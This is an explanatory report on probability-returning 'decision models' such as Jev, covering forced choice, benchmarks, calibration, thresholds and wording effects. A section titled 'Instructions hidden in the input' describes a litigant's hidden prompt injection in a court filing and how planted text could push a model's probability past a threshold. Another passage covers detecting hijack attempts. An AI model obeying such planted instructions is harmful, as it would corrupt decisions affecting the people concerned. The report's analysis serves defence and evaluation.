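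Court filings give a rough idea of how much each sense matters. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by 19 October 2026. The best-known kind is the citation of a case that doesn't exist, but in 933 of these matters someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A research tool that could only pick from a list of real cases could not invent one, but it could still pick a case that doesn't support the point.

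### The discount that Air Canada did not offer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and passengers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

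In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers (2024), the member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost 979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

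The 90-day rule was invented, since Air Canada had no such rule, but it is less clear who invented it. Rivers notes that the airline did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot may well have been an older kind that selects prepared replies, in which case a person wrote the false sentence or forgot to remove it. A fixed list of replies does not prevent such errors, as the dispute over the Tessa chatbot also suggested.

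A decision model in the chatbot's place could not have written the deadline. But if the site had offered the question "Can this passenger apply after travelling?" and displayed "yes, 0.94", Moffatt would presumably have booked the same two flights and lost the same 650.88 dollars. He lost the money because he believed he could apply after travelling, and the "yes" would have given him the same false belief.

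### When none of the options is true

A decision model's probabilities add up to 1, so with $K$ options the highest is always at least $1/K$. If someone sends a job application to a support inbox whose only options are billing, technical support and sales, the model must give one of the three teams a probability of at least 0.33, even though none of them fits. This is forced choice, and it also occurs when one of the options is correct but the input lacks the facts needed to identify it.

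The crude decision model described earlier reads the probabilities of the letters A, B and C from a chatbot's network and rescales them to add up to 1. This discards the total probability the network gave to the three letters. If the network gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, rescaling yields 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If it gives them 0.006, 0.002 and 0.001, rescaling yields the same three numbers, even though the network put more than 99% of its probability on something else.

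In practice, very little probability falls outside the options. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) instructed two open-weight language models to reply only with an option's code, and the models put a median of at least 99.7% of their probability on valid codes. So only the way the probability is spread over the options could reveal that none of them fits, and a developer would hope for a nearly even split when none does.

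Jev often does not come close to one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports Jev's mean confidence on lists from which the researchers had removed every correct choice. It was around 0.6 on lists built from general-knowledge questions, around 0.8 on lists of software tools, and highest, at 0.83, on lists from cases of the European Court of Human Rights.

Missing evidence has a similar effect. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports what an open decision model does with documents that contain only boilerplate. Its mean confidence was 0.57, and on a three-way question about sentiment it gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents. Two fine-tuned versions were more confident still, at 0.67 and 0.83. This can happen by accident when a document is too long and software cuts off the part that mattered. Over five questions, the model was right on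 26.4% of such cut requests, while random guessing would have scored 27.0% and always naming the commonest label 35.6%. (Jev's own service rejected the one overlong request that Deußer and colleagues sent, which is much safer than cutting it.)

### Asking Jev whether it will rain today

In *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, Rao (2026) gives the simplest published example of missing evidence by asking several models, "Is it going to rain today?" A conventional language model first identified what information it would need and what it could not get, while Jev answered immediately. Rao describes Jev's answer as a bare true or false, but Jev returns a probability for such questions, so if a user sees "true" or "false", another program has converted the number into a word.

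Any number the model returns has no evidence behind it, because the question names no place and comes with no forecast. The model might return something like the general frequency of rain in its training text, and the program can't distinguish that number from a real forecast. The numbers in the table below are made up and assume a model that handles the extra option well.

| Input | Yes/no question | Choice question: yes, no, cannot tell |
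| --- | --- | --- |
| the question alone | 0.50 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.92 |
| "Forecast for Bergen today: 50% chance of rain" | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
| "Forecast for Bergen today: 90% chance of rain" | 0.90 | 0.87, 0.10, 0.03 |

The yes/no question gives 0.50 both when the input has no information about rain and when the forecast is evenly balanced. The choice question separates the two cases. Jev's yes/no type has no list of answers to extend, so a developer who wants to add "cannot tell" has to rewrite the question as a choice. Alternatively, the developer can keep the yes/no question, add a second one such as "Does the input contain a weather forecast for today?", and have the program ignore the answer about rain when the answer to the second question is low.

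Neither version produces a forecast. The program still has to ask the user where they are, query a weather service or pass the case to a person. Rao advises putting all the relevant information into the input before asking the model. That works when the developer knows in advance what is relevant, which is easier for a question about rain than for a benefits claim.

### What a "none of these" option costs

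A "none of the above" option is useful only if the model chooses it in the right cases, and results vary widely. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 150 kinds of user request and one option for anything else. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that fit none of the 150 kinds, and it was right 94.1% of the time when it did so. In the test with the correct choices removed, Jev picked "none of the above" for 84% to 100% of the lists of tools and general-knowledge answers, but for only 37% of the human-rights lists. Without that option, it had been most confident on the human-rights lists.

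The results look worse in medicine. According to *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Jev answered 86.5% of ordinary exam questions correctly but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 17 of the 162 questions (10.5%) where that was right. A hundred of those questions were about an organ that does not exist. Jev gave a substantive answer to 52 of them, chose "none of the above" for 38 and chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 10. GPT-6 Sol, a text-writing model from OpenAI, recognised even fewer of the unanswerable questions, at most 8.6%, so being able to write text did not solve the problem. Neither model was told that some questions might have no answer. In older tests with GPT-4o, such a warning raised the share of unanswerable questions it recognised from 3.7% to around half.

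A warning may not be enough for Jev. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) let it hand questions to a stronger model and told it to do so when unsure. Jev handed over 1.6% of the items, and did so on 3 of its 40 errors. The request is harder than it looks because the text of a case can show that a forecast is missing, but not whether Jev would get the answer wrong.

A model can also reject all the options too often. Demir tested this with passages from American court opinions, each citing a case for its holding (what the court decided). The models had to pick the right holding from five or reject them all. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was to reject all five. The first four models in the table are decision models, and the other two write text.

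| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Rejected all when one was right | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |

Overall, pplx-decider is clearly more accurate than Jev. But it picked a holding about 940 times when none was right, compared with about 500 times for Jev. The tradeoff is that Jev also rejected about 950 passages that did have a right answer, compared with about 65 for pplx-decider. If a wrong citation could lead to sanctions and a needless rejection wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time, Jev's errors may be preferable. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless rejection, so each firm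 has to make its own estimate.

Using the two models together helped more than choosing one. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of the cases. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, that rate fell to 9.4%. However, the share of cases sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### The broadest test of Jev so far

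Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 public datasets in September 2026, sending 346,009 requests for $9.15. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then did not change it. They also sent the same requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B from Google, and read the probabilities of the options after a single run of each network. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on 9 and the same on one, and it beat Gemma on all 37. Many of the leads over Qwen were small. In 11 of the 27 leads, the two models' margins of error did not overlap.

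Jev is very good at easy tasks. It labelled film reviews as positive or negative with about 96% accuracy, picked the sensible continuation of an everyday scene 95.5% of the time, and answered 98.8% of a set of school science questions correctly.

Jev's scores on old, well-known English tests may be inflated. In MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%). Both open models showed the opposite pattern, and TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic as a weakness. Shuffling the answers made no difference. Deußer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Jev's training data included these questions, though they could not confirm this without seeing the data.

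Its worst result came from a set of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts. Jev had to say whether each was void under German law, and about 37 were. Accuracy is useless here because a model that never flags anything scores 95%. The paper therefore uses $F_1$, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged clauses that are void, with recall $R$, the share of void clauses that the model flags:

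$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Jev scored 0.204, where 1 is perfect. Flagging every clause would have scored 0.09, and Qwen, which flagged none, scored zero. A company that used Jev to check its contracts would get a yes or no for every clause, and nothing in the format would suggest that this question is much harder than the film reviews.

Language has a similarly large effect. On a reading test with four possible answers, Jev was right 97.2% of the time in English and at least 90% of the time in 71 of the 122 language varieties. In Nigerian Fulfulde it was right only 37.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On a test of sorting sentences into seven topics, it scored 19.6% in Santali written in its own script, barely above the 14% expected from guessing. A chatbot can reply that it does not understand a message in Santali, but a decision model has to return one of the seven topics unless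 the developer adds an eighth option for such cases.

When Jev rates texts on ordered levels, it matches human raters better on wording than on truth. Deußer and colleagues measured how well Jev's ranking of texts agreed with that of human raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Jev scored 0.89 when rating how similar two sentences are, but only 0.37 when rating how correct an AI assistant's answer is and 0.40 when rating how helpful it is. Qwen did about as well or slightly better on most of these scales. The same gap appears when models judge which of two answers is better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) summarises results from Li and colleagues, who found an earlier release of Jev competitive on ordinary preferences but 9 to 20 points behind the leading text-writing judges when the task required verifying correctness.

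Some of Jev's errors came from the threshold rather than the model. For one dataset, it answered eight yes/no questions about each passage from online terms of service, one for each kind of unfair term. It ranked the passages extremely well, but its probabilities were too high because it answers each question separately, without information about how rare unfair terms are. At a threshold of 0.5, its $F_1$ over all eight kinds was 0.50. Deußer and colleagues then used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each kind, which raised the score to 0.75 without changing the model. On the German clauses, a new threshold did not help, because Jev had not ranked the void clauses above the valid ones well enough for any cut-off to work.

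So a developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 may get much worse results than the model can produce, but finding a better threshold requires labelled examples, which decision models were supposed to make unnecessary. The study also has limits that could have affected its results in either direction. Different wording might have helped on the German clauses, and the open models might have done better if they had written out their reasoning before answering. Deußer and colleagues sent each request only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

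### When one decision leads to the next

All the results above come from single questions, but in uses such as browser control, each choice changes the next situation. Deußer and colleagues tested such sequences of choices with five games. At every step, Jev received the state of the game and a list of legal moves, and the program carried out the most probable one. The figures are the shares of games won or tasks completed.

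| Game | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Reference player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 35.1% | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 42.2% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Finding objects on a grid (BabyAI-Text) | 20.8% | 16.8% | 100% |
| Crossing slippery ice (FrozenLake) | 13.4% | 9.4% | 74.8% |
| Blackjack | 42.6% | 41.2% | 44.0% |

In blackjack, the right move depends only on the cards in view, and Jev chose it in 90% of its decisions. In the household tasks, nearly 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two, and in 21 of the 134 games it took the same useless action at least ten times in a row, even though the input included the history of every attempt.

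Yang and colleagues found a likely cause by giving Jev logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev could always report what happened to someone on a given day. When it had to work out which projects a person belonged to after sixteen changes, its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. With everyone else's entries removed, it made no errors, so it can combine sixteen changes but has trouble picking them out from similar records. A text-writing model that worked through the log step by step correctly answered 96% of the items with two or more changes. A long game produces a log like this, with many near-identical entries, only a few of which still matter.

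In the ice game, Jev almost always moved towards the goal, even when the safest move was along a wall and even when the input spelled out the right strategy. A developer can address this by adding to each option a description of where the move could land, which largely removed the failure. Jev could compare outcomes it was given, but it did not work them out from the rules.

### Instructions hidden in the input

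A decision model reads text written by other people, some of whom have an interest in its answer. In the summer of 2026, a person suing a healthcare company in Connecticut filed court documents with hidden passages that told any AI system processing them to side with the filing (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). Someone at the court noticed that the pages looked odd. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., sanctioned the litigant in a 14-page decision and compared the attempt to having a machine communicate secretly with a juror. The litigant called it an audit of the court's systems. The attempt could not have worked because the court does not use AI to process documents.

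A court that did use AI would still face risks from planted text if the model returned only a decision. The text can't make a decision model write a threat or reveal a password, since the model has no way of writing either. But it may move a probability across a threshold, which could be all that the person who planted it wanted. A probability that planted text has raised from 0.41 to 0.83 looks like any other result, whereas a chatbot that has followed a hidden instruction may reveal this through an odd sentence in its reply.

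Text can mislead a decision model without containing an instruction. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary to the end of their logs that omitted the latest change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the log, even though the input also contained the full record. Jev's confidence barely distinguished these mistakes from its right answers. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence 83% of the time when the mistake is Jev's own, but only 53% of the time when the false summary caused it.

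Decision models can also help detect planted instructions. Deußer and colleagues tested this on a small set of 116 messages. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half of the messages with planted instructions. It generally scored those messages higher than the others, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

### What an option sets in motion

In the text adventures that Deußer and colleagues used, every move came from a list of legal commands, and Jev never chose anything outside it. It still failed 15 of the 30 cooking games, and in 9 of those it ruined an ingredient by cooking it differently from the recipe. "Fry the carrot" was a legal command even when the recipe called for another method, and frying could not be undone.

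Once a program has applied a threshold, an answer to a yes/no question contains at most one bit of information, but this doesn't limit the consequences, which come from the code that runs when the answer arrives. The same "yes" can put a message in a spam folder, cancel a flight or stop a family's housing benefit. Jev has no information about which of these will happen unless the developer describes it, and the description may be wrong.

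Low prices add to this. In Demir's test, Jev cost $0.035 per thousand questions, so a million decisions would cost about $35. If 97% of them are right, 30,000 are wrong. A company that paid people to make a million decisions would need a large staff, and some of them might notice the same mistake recurring.

To judge the risk, a reviewer has to find out what each option triggers in the program, whether anyone can undo it and how soon the affected person would notice. Those consequences can change while the options stay the same. For example, "suspicious" might at first send a claim to a clerk, but a year later someone might change the program so that "suspicious" stops the payment, in order to clear a backlog. The model, the question and the accuracy figures would be the same as when the company approved the system, but a false alarm would now leave a claimant without money for rent instead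 of taking up five minutes of a clerk's time.

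## Whether the stated probability can be trusted

A program usually runs the code for an option only when the model's probability reaches a threshold, so it relies on the probability as well as the answer. A developer who lets a program approve invoices at 0.95 and above assumes that at most about one approval in twenty will be wrong. That assumption holds only if the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

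### What calibration measures

This match is called calibration. If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9, and 80 are right. It is over-confident by 0.10. Suppose it gives another 100 answers at 0.6, and 65 are right. There it is under-confident by 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers behind each:

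$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar c_b-\bar a_b\rvert=\frac{100}{200}\times 0.10+\frac{100}{200}\times 0.05=0.075$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\bar c_b$ is the average probability in the bin, and $\bar a_b$ is the share of its answers that are right. Real models return many different probabilities, so researchers sort them into ten or fifteen bins. Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely scores exactly zero, because if it gives 100 answers at 0.9, chance alone will often make 87 or 93 of them right instead of 90.

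ECE can also be zero when the probabilities are badly wrong for some groups of people. Suppose an insurer runs a model on 1,000 claims, and the model gives every answer a probability of 0.9. If 900 answers are right, the ECE is zero. But suppose the model is right on 760 of the 800 claims in English and only 140 of the 200 in Spanish. The insurer would expect 20 errors among the Spanish claims and get 60. It has to measure calibration separately for each language to find this out.

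Calibration can differ as much between tasks as between groups. Rafe and Das sent the same requests to eight decision models, including Jev, and four generative models, and scored trained classifiers on the same test items. Jev's calibration error was 0.033 on office workflow decisions and 0.032 on sorting requests into 150 categories, but 0.251 on four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack. Rafe and Das then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses a single factor to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This cut every decision model's error to between 0.026 and 0.038 when the four tasks were measured together. Error on individual tasks was still as high as 0.105, because the combined measure let over-confidence on one task cancel out under-confidence on another.

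A calibrated model can also be useless. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. ICLR's *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration gives reliable estimates of average losses but does not make a model useful for single decisions. In an extreme case from Rafe and Das's results, the multilingual version of Laya had a calibration error of 0.031 on the 150 kinds of request, practically the same as Jev's, but Laya was right only 0.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for Jev. The list of options was too long for Laya's input limit, so it was close to guessing, and its low probabilities matched its low accuracy.

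### Too cautious on most questions, too sure on some

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most careful test of calibration so far. Its programs generate new support tickets, emails, log entries and similar texts, which no model can have seen in training, and compute the right answer from a rule stated in the question. The paper tests Jev, two versions of Laya and three of Kev, and divides each model's calibration error by the error a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance.

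Almost every model's error was larger than chance would explain. Jev's error was 2.2 times the level expected from chance when it assigned priorities to tickets and 4.3 times when it looked for phishing emails. It was under-confident on all the main questions, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied, but over-confident on a separate question about the intent behind messages to an AI assistant.

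Jev's top probability was also too high when the input lacked a necessary fact. The priority rule adds a point for customers in the gold or enterprise tier. When the researchers deleted the tier from the tickets, two neighbouring priority levels fitted equally well, so a calibrated model would have given each about 0.5. Jev gave its top level 0.89 on average. Temperature scaling can't fix both this and the probabilities that are too low, because a factor that raises those would also raise the 0.89.

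### The confidence score

The confidence score that decision models often return beside their probabilities is easy to mistake for a second opinion. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, worked out where it comes from in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. For all seven decision models tested, the score followed exactly from the top probability $p_{\max}$ and the number of options $K$:

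$$c=\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{K-1}$$

The score is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the options and 1 when one option has all of it. A top probability of 0.7 gives $(2\times0.7-1)/1=0.4$ with two options and $(4\times0.7-1)/3=0.6$ with four. TypeSafe AI's own service may use a different formula for Jev.

Ollama computes the confidence score from the probabilities alone, so the score adds no evidence about whether the answer is right. For a given number of options, sorting cases by confidence puts them in the same order as sorting by top probability. On a two-option question, a probability of at least 0.9 and a confidence of at least 0.8 are the same condition, so a developer who requires both has not added a second check.

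Comparing the confidence score with a fixed threshold can still cause problems. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a top probability of 0.9 with two options but only 0.85 with four, so adding options to a question lowers the top probability needed to pass the threshold. A software update can also change the score. An earlier version of Ollama used a different formula, based on how spread out all the probabilities are. For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844. A program with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have sent this case to a person before the update and acted on it afterwards, although the model had not changed.

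Merging options makes the confidence score misleading. If a model returns 0.40 for "yes" and 0.30 each for "no" and "unclear", and the program treats the last two as "not yes", then "not yes" has a probability of 0.60. The confidence score remains 0.10, because Ollama computed it from the 0.40. On the one benchmark where Delaunay merged options this way, the merged probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence score did for all seven models.

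### Acting on some answers and referring the rest

Selective automation is the use of a decision gate to automate some cases and refer the rest to a person. To set it up, a company collects cases with known answers, runs the model on them and sorts the results by top probability. For each possible threshold it then counts two things: the coverage, which is the share of cases the software would handle alone, and the risk, which is the share of those cases it would get wrong. It picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable risk and checks it on cases it has not used yet. Once the system is running, staff see the referred cases, but somebody also has to check a sample of the automated ones, since otherwise nobody would notice the confident errors. (How well people review such cases is a question for a later section.)

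Rafe and Das tested this with a target risk of 5%. The table shows how many decisions Jev could handle alone under three ways of choosing the threshold.

| How the threshold was chosen | Sorting requests into 150 kinds | Office workflow decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in hindsight, on the test cases | 93% | 13% |
| on separate cases | 93%, with 4.9% wrong | 17%, with 5.8% wrong |
| with a statistical guarantee | 53%, with 0.9% wrong | 8% |

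The guarantee means that the chosen threshold has at least a 90% probability of keeping the risk at or below 5%, provided that future cases resemble those used to set it. Meeting it greatly reduces the share of cases the model can handle alone. On the four social-science tasks combined, Jev could handle almost no cases alone at that risk level, so a company would have to pay for both the model and human review of nearly every case.

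Jev was well calibrated on both tasks in the table, with almost identical calibration error. But on the workflow decisions it was right only 73.2% of the time, and its probabilities rarely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful. On the TypedBench priority question, Jev's were too low, but they ranked its answers so well that it could have handled 80% of the tickets at a risk of 5%.

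The risk figures cover only requests that belong to one of the 150 kinds. When Rafe and Das added 200 requests that belonged to none, Jev handled 31% of them as if they belonged to one. Adding an option for such requests reduced this to 19.5%. Without that option, Kev-9B handled only 1.5% of them, but it also handled by itself only 61% of the requests that did fit one of the kinds, compared with 92% for Jev.

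### When a false approval costs more than a false rejection

A 5% target treats all errors alike, but paying a fraudulent claim and refusing an honest one rarely cost the same. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is honest, $A$ the cost of a false approval and $R$ the cost of a false rejection. Approving costs $(1-p)A$ on average and rejecting costs $pR$, so approving is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{A}{A+R}$$

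With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a false approval costs $800 and a false rejection $100, it is 800/900, or about 0.89.

The formula assumes that the model is calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 100 claims a 0.9 probability of being honest, so the program approves them all. If 90 are honest, the ten false approvals cost $8,000, slightly less than the $9,000 cost of rejecting them all. If only 80 are honest, as in the first example of this section, the false approvals cost $16,000, twice the $8,000 cost of rejecting them all.

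Referring a case to a person adds a third choice with its own cost, $V$. The program should approve without review when $(1-p)A<V$ and reject without review when $pR<V$. If a review costs $20, it should approve when $p$ is above 0.975, reject when $p$ is below 0.20 and refer everything in between. These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. If $R$ includes only the company's lost business and not the harm to an honest claimant who is refused, the program will reject people too readily.

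TypedBench shows how badly the formula can work with imperfect probabilities. In one test, missing a phishing email cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the program should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's answers were nearly all correct, but it was too cautious to give harmless emails a probability that low. The program therefore flagged 498 of 500 emails, including all but two of the 243 harmless ones. A plain threshold of 0.5 would have missed eight attacks and raised no false alarms, which was cheaper even at 20 to one. (In a larger run, the extra cost came from a single email template, so its size is uncertain.)

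When models assigned ticket priorities, setting a level too low was penalized twice as much as setting it too high. Acting on Jev's probabilities led to a penalty of 2,300 units per 10,000 tickets, compared with 1,080 for taking its top answer. For Kev-4B, a much less accurate model, using the probabilities reduced the penalty from 8,980 to 5,000. A developer can't tell in advance whether the probabilities will help, so it is safer to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest penalty. Deußer and colleagues also used this method to greatly improve Jev's detection of unfair contract terms without changing the model.

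### The same question in other words

A threshold set for one wording of a question may not suit another. The TypedBench priority question includes its full scoring rule: zero to two points for urgency, one more if the customer is angry, one more for the gold or enterprise tier, and a maximum of four. Sharma and colleagues wrote the question in six equivalent ways and ran each on 500 tickets. Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across the wordings, and Kev-9B's from 47.6% to 66.0%. A vendor who tested only one wording could honestly report almost any figure in its model's range.

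The tickets are simpler than real mail because the programs build them from templates. A small classifier trained on similar tickets got every one right, so the swing does not come from unclear cases. The swing might be smaller or larger on real tickets.

Reversing a question can matter as much. Jev was right 99% of the time both when asked whether an email was phishing and when asked whether it was legitimate ("NOT a phishing or social-engineering attack"). Its accuracy fell to 76% when it was asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

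Delaunay found a similar problem with a yes/no question about 300 invented emergency patients. Of these, 100 were in mortal danger, 100 were urgent and 100 had minor complaints. The question was "Does the patient require immediate care?", and yes was correct only for the patients in mortal danger. Tev1-4B, an open decision model from the company Together AI, also answered yes for all the urgent patients, so its accuracy was 66.7%. Many nurses might have read the question the same way. When Delaunay asked whether the patient needed immediate life-saving resuscitation rather than urgent or non-urgent care, accuracy rose to 88.7% and calibration error fell from 0.269 to 0.070.

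For a hospital, the second version may still be worse. It produced no false alarms among the urgent patients, and the minor cases had produced none even with the original wording, so its 34 remaining errors were almost certainly all missed patients in mortal danger. The original wording had missed none of these patients. The second version's accuracy and calibration were better even though its errors were more dangerous, because neither measure distinguishes missed patients from false alarms.

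The names of the options also matter. Rafe and Das took yes/no questions and swapped the names but not the descriptions, so that "yes" was paired with the description of a no. If Jev had followed the descriptions, it would have chosen the same description as before. Instead, it switched to the other description 50.5% of the time on the workflow questions and 97.2% of the time on the question about personal attacks. Kev-9B and three other open models switched much less often, in 4.2% to 6.5% of the workflow questions. When the names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of Jev's answers changed. Nobody would swap "yes" and "no" on purpose, but someone may well narrow the description of an option called "approve" without renaming it.

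### Probabilities that should add up

If a model gives an invoice a 0.7 chance of being genuine and a 0.6 chance of being fake, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we can tell without knowing whether the invoice is genuine. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) used this kind of check on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a statement may follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the study asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B whether it applies, whether it does not, and whether one of the other two does. It also asked them which of the three applies. It obtained Qwen's probabilities both from the network's distribution over the first token of its answer and by asking the model to write them down.

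| 480 pairs of a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev did best, but its distance from 1 was still about five times what its run-to-run variation would explain. The errors add up over three labels. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. At those prices, buying a bet on each label that pays $1 if the label applies would cost $1.14 on average and always return $1.

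Jev was least consistent when it was least sure. When it gave a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities of the statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. The average difference was only 0.018 when the statement's probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Phrasing therefore matters most in the doubtful cases, where a developer most needs a reliable threshold.

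Jev's probability for a label also depended on the type of question. Its probabilities for the same label in a yes/no question and a choice question differed by 0.091 on average, so a threshold tuned on one type does not carry over to the other. Sending an identical request twice gave probabilities that differed by 0.012 on average. With a threshold of 0.90, even that small difference can determine whether a person sees a case at 0.89. The study used only one wording for each type of question, so some of the inconsistency may come from wording rather than logic.

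### Bundled questions and shuffled options

Two independent tests support TypeSafe AI's statement that Jev keeps the questions in a request separate. In the test by Li and colleagues, putting ten questions in one request changed Jev's answers no more than repeating the request did. Sharma and colleagues added up to 20 questions, some designed to interfere, such as one telling the model to ignore the others. At most 3% of the priority answers changed for any model they tested.

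Other decision models also accept several questions in one request but do not process them separately, so one question can affect the answer to another. Delaunay sent 900 inputs to seven open models in Ollama, asking a choice question and a yes/no question first in separate requests and then in the same request. Combining the questions changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes/no answers. For four of the seven models, fewer than 0.5% of the answers changed.

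No order of the questions kept every model's answers stable. The smaller Clef model changed 13.1% of its answers to the yes/no question when that question came second and 0.9% when it came first, whereas Nimble-9B changed more of its answers to whichever question came first. Adding an irrelevant question about whether the text was in English had almost no effect, which suggests that the interference depends on the content of the other question. Shuffling the options had the largest effect on the smallest model from Together AI, which changed 9.8% of its choices.

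These results apply to the models as Ollama runs them, and Delaunay did not repeat the test elsewhere. One model's interference disappeared after an Ollama update. A company that runs an open model should therefore repeat such tests whenever it updates the software around the model, even if the model file stays the same.

### Compared with confident prose

Vendors argue that a probability is more useful to software than text is. TypeSafe AI says code can branch on its probabilities, sort by them and route with them. If a chatbot writes "This is clearly a phishing email", a program has no number to compare with a threshold, and the word "clearly" may mean very little. A stated probability can be wrong too, but a buyer can test it on known cases and correct it. Every measurement in this section relied on being able to test probabilities this way. This is a good argument for buying a model whose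 probabilities the buyer will test, but not for trusting the vendor's probabilities without testing them. According to Sharma and colleagues, TypeSafe AI's own evaluation compared Jev with the average of two leading language models and not with known right answers, so it could not show that Jev is calibrated.

A company can also ask a chatbot to write a probability for each option. Rafe and Das did this with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and also read the probabilities directly from its network. The table gives the calibration errors before any correction.

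| Task | Jev | Gemma, written | Gemma, from the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workflow decisions | 0.033 | 0.106 | 0.244 |
| Sorting requests into 150 kinds | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Four social-science tasks | 0.251 | 0.258 | 0.409 |

Jev was clearly better calibrated than Gemma's written probabilities on one of three tasks. Gemma's probabilities were worst when taken directly from the network, where its top option got at least 0.999 in 78% of the workflow decisions. So taking a probability directly from the network does not make it trustworthy. Any advantage Jev has must come from its training, and that advantage varies by task.

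Testing the probabilities takes labelled cases, and a company that has many of them could instead train its own classifier. Rafe and Das trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on each task's own labels. It was right on 79.3% of the workflow decisions and 95.3% of the 150-way sorting, compared with 73.2% and 91.3% for Jev. Setting a threshold usually takes far fewer labels than training a classifier, so Jev may still be the better choice for a company with only a few hundred labelled cases.

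A model that reasons in writing can also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, a problem that a decision model avoids. Delaunay gave Qwen3.5-4B 300 messages, half of them attempts to hijack an AI system, and let it reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens about whether each one was an attack. When it finished, it was right 96.6% of the time. But it ran out of tokens on 63 messages, 59 of which were attacks. The program treated unfinished answers as "harmless", so the system caught only 55% of the attacks. Gemma4-8B, which reasoned more briefly, always finished and caught 83%.

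Many of the missed attacks got through because the program allowed messages without a verdict by default. Had it blocked them, it would have caught 142 of the 150 attacks and blocked four harmless messages. Tev1-4B, a decision model built on the same network as Qwen3.5-4B, always returned an answer, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 27% of the attacks. With a threshold tuned to allow 1% false alarms, it missed 4%. A program can detect an unfinished reply and refer the message to a person, but it can't distinguish an attack that receives a low probability from a harmless message.

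## Discrimination that a score can hide

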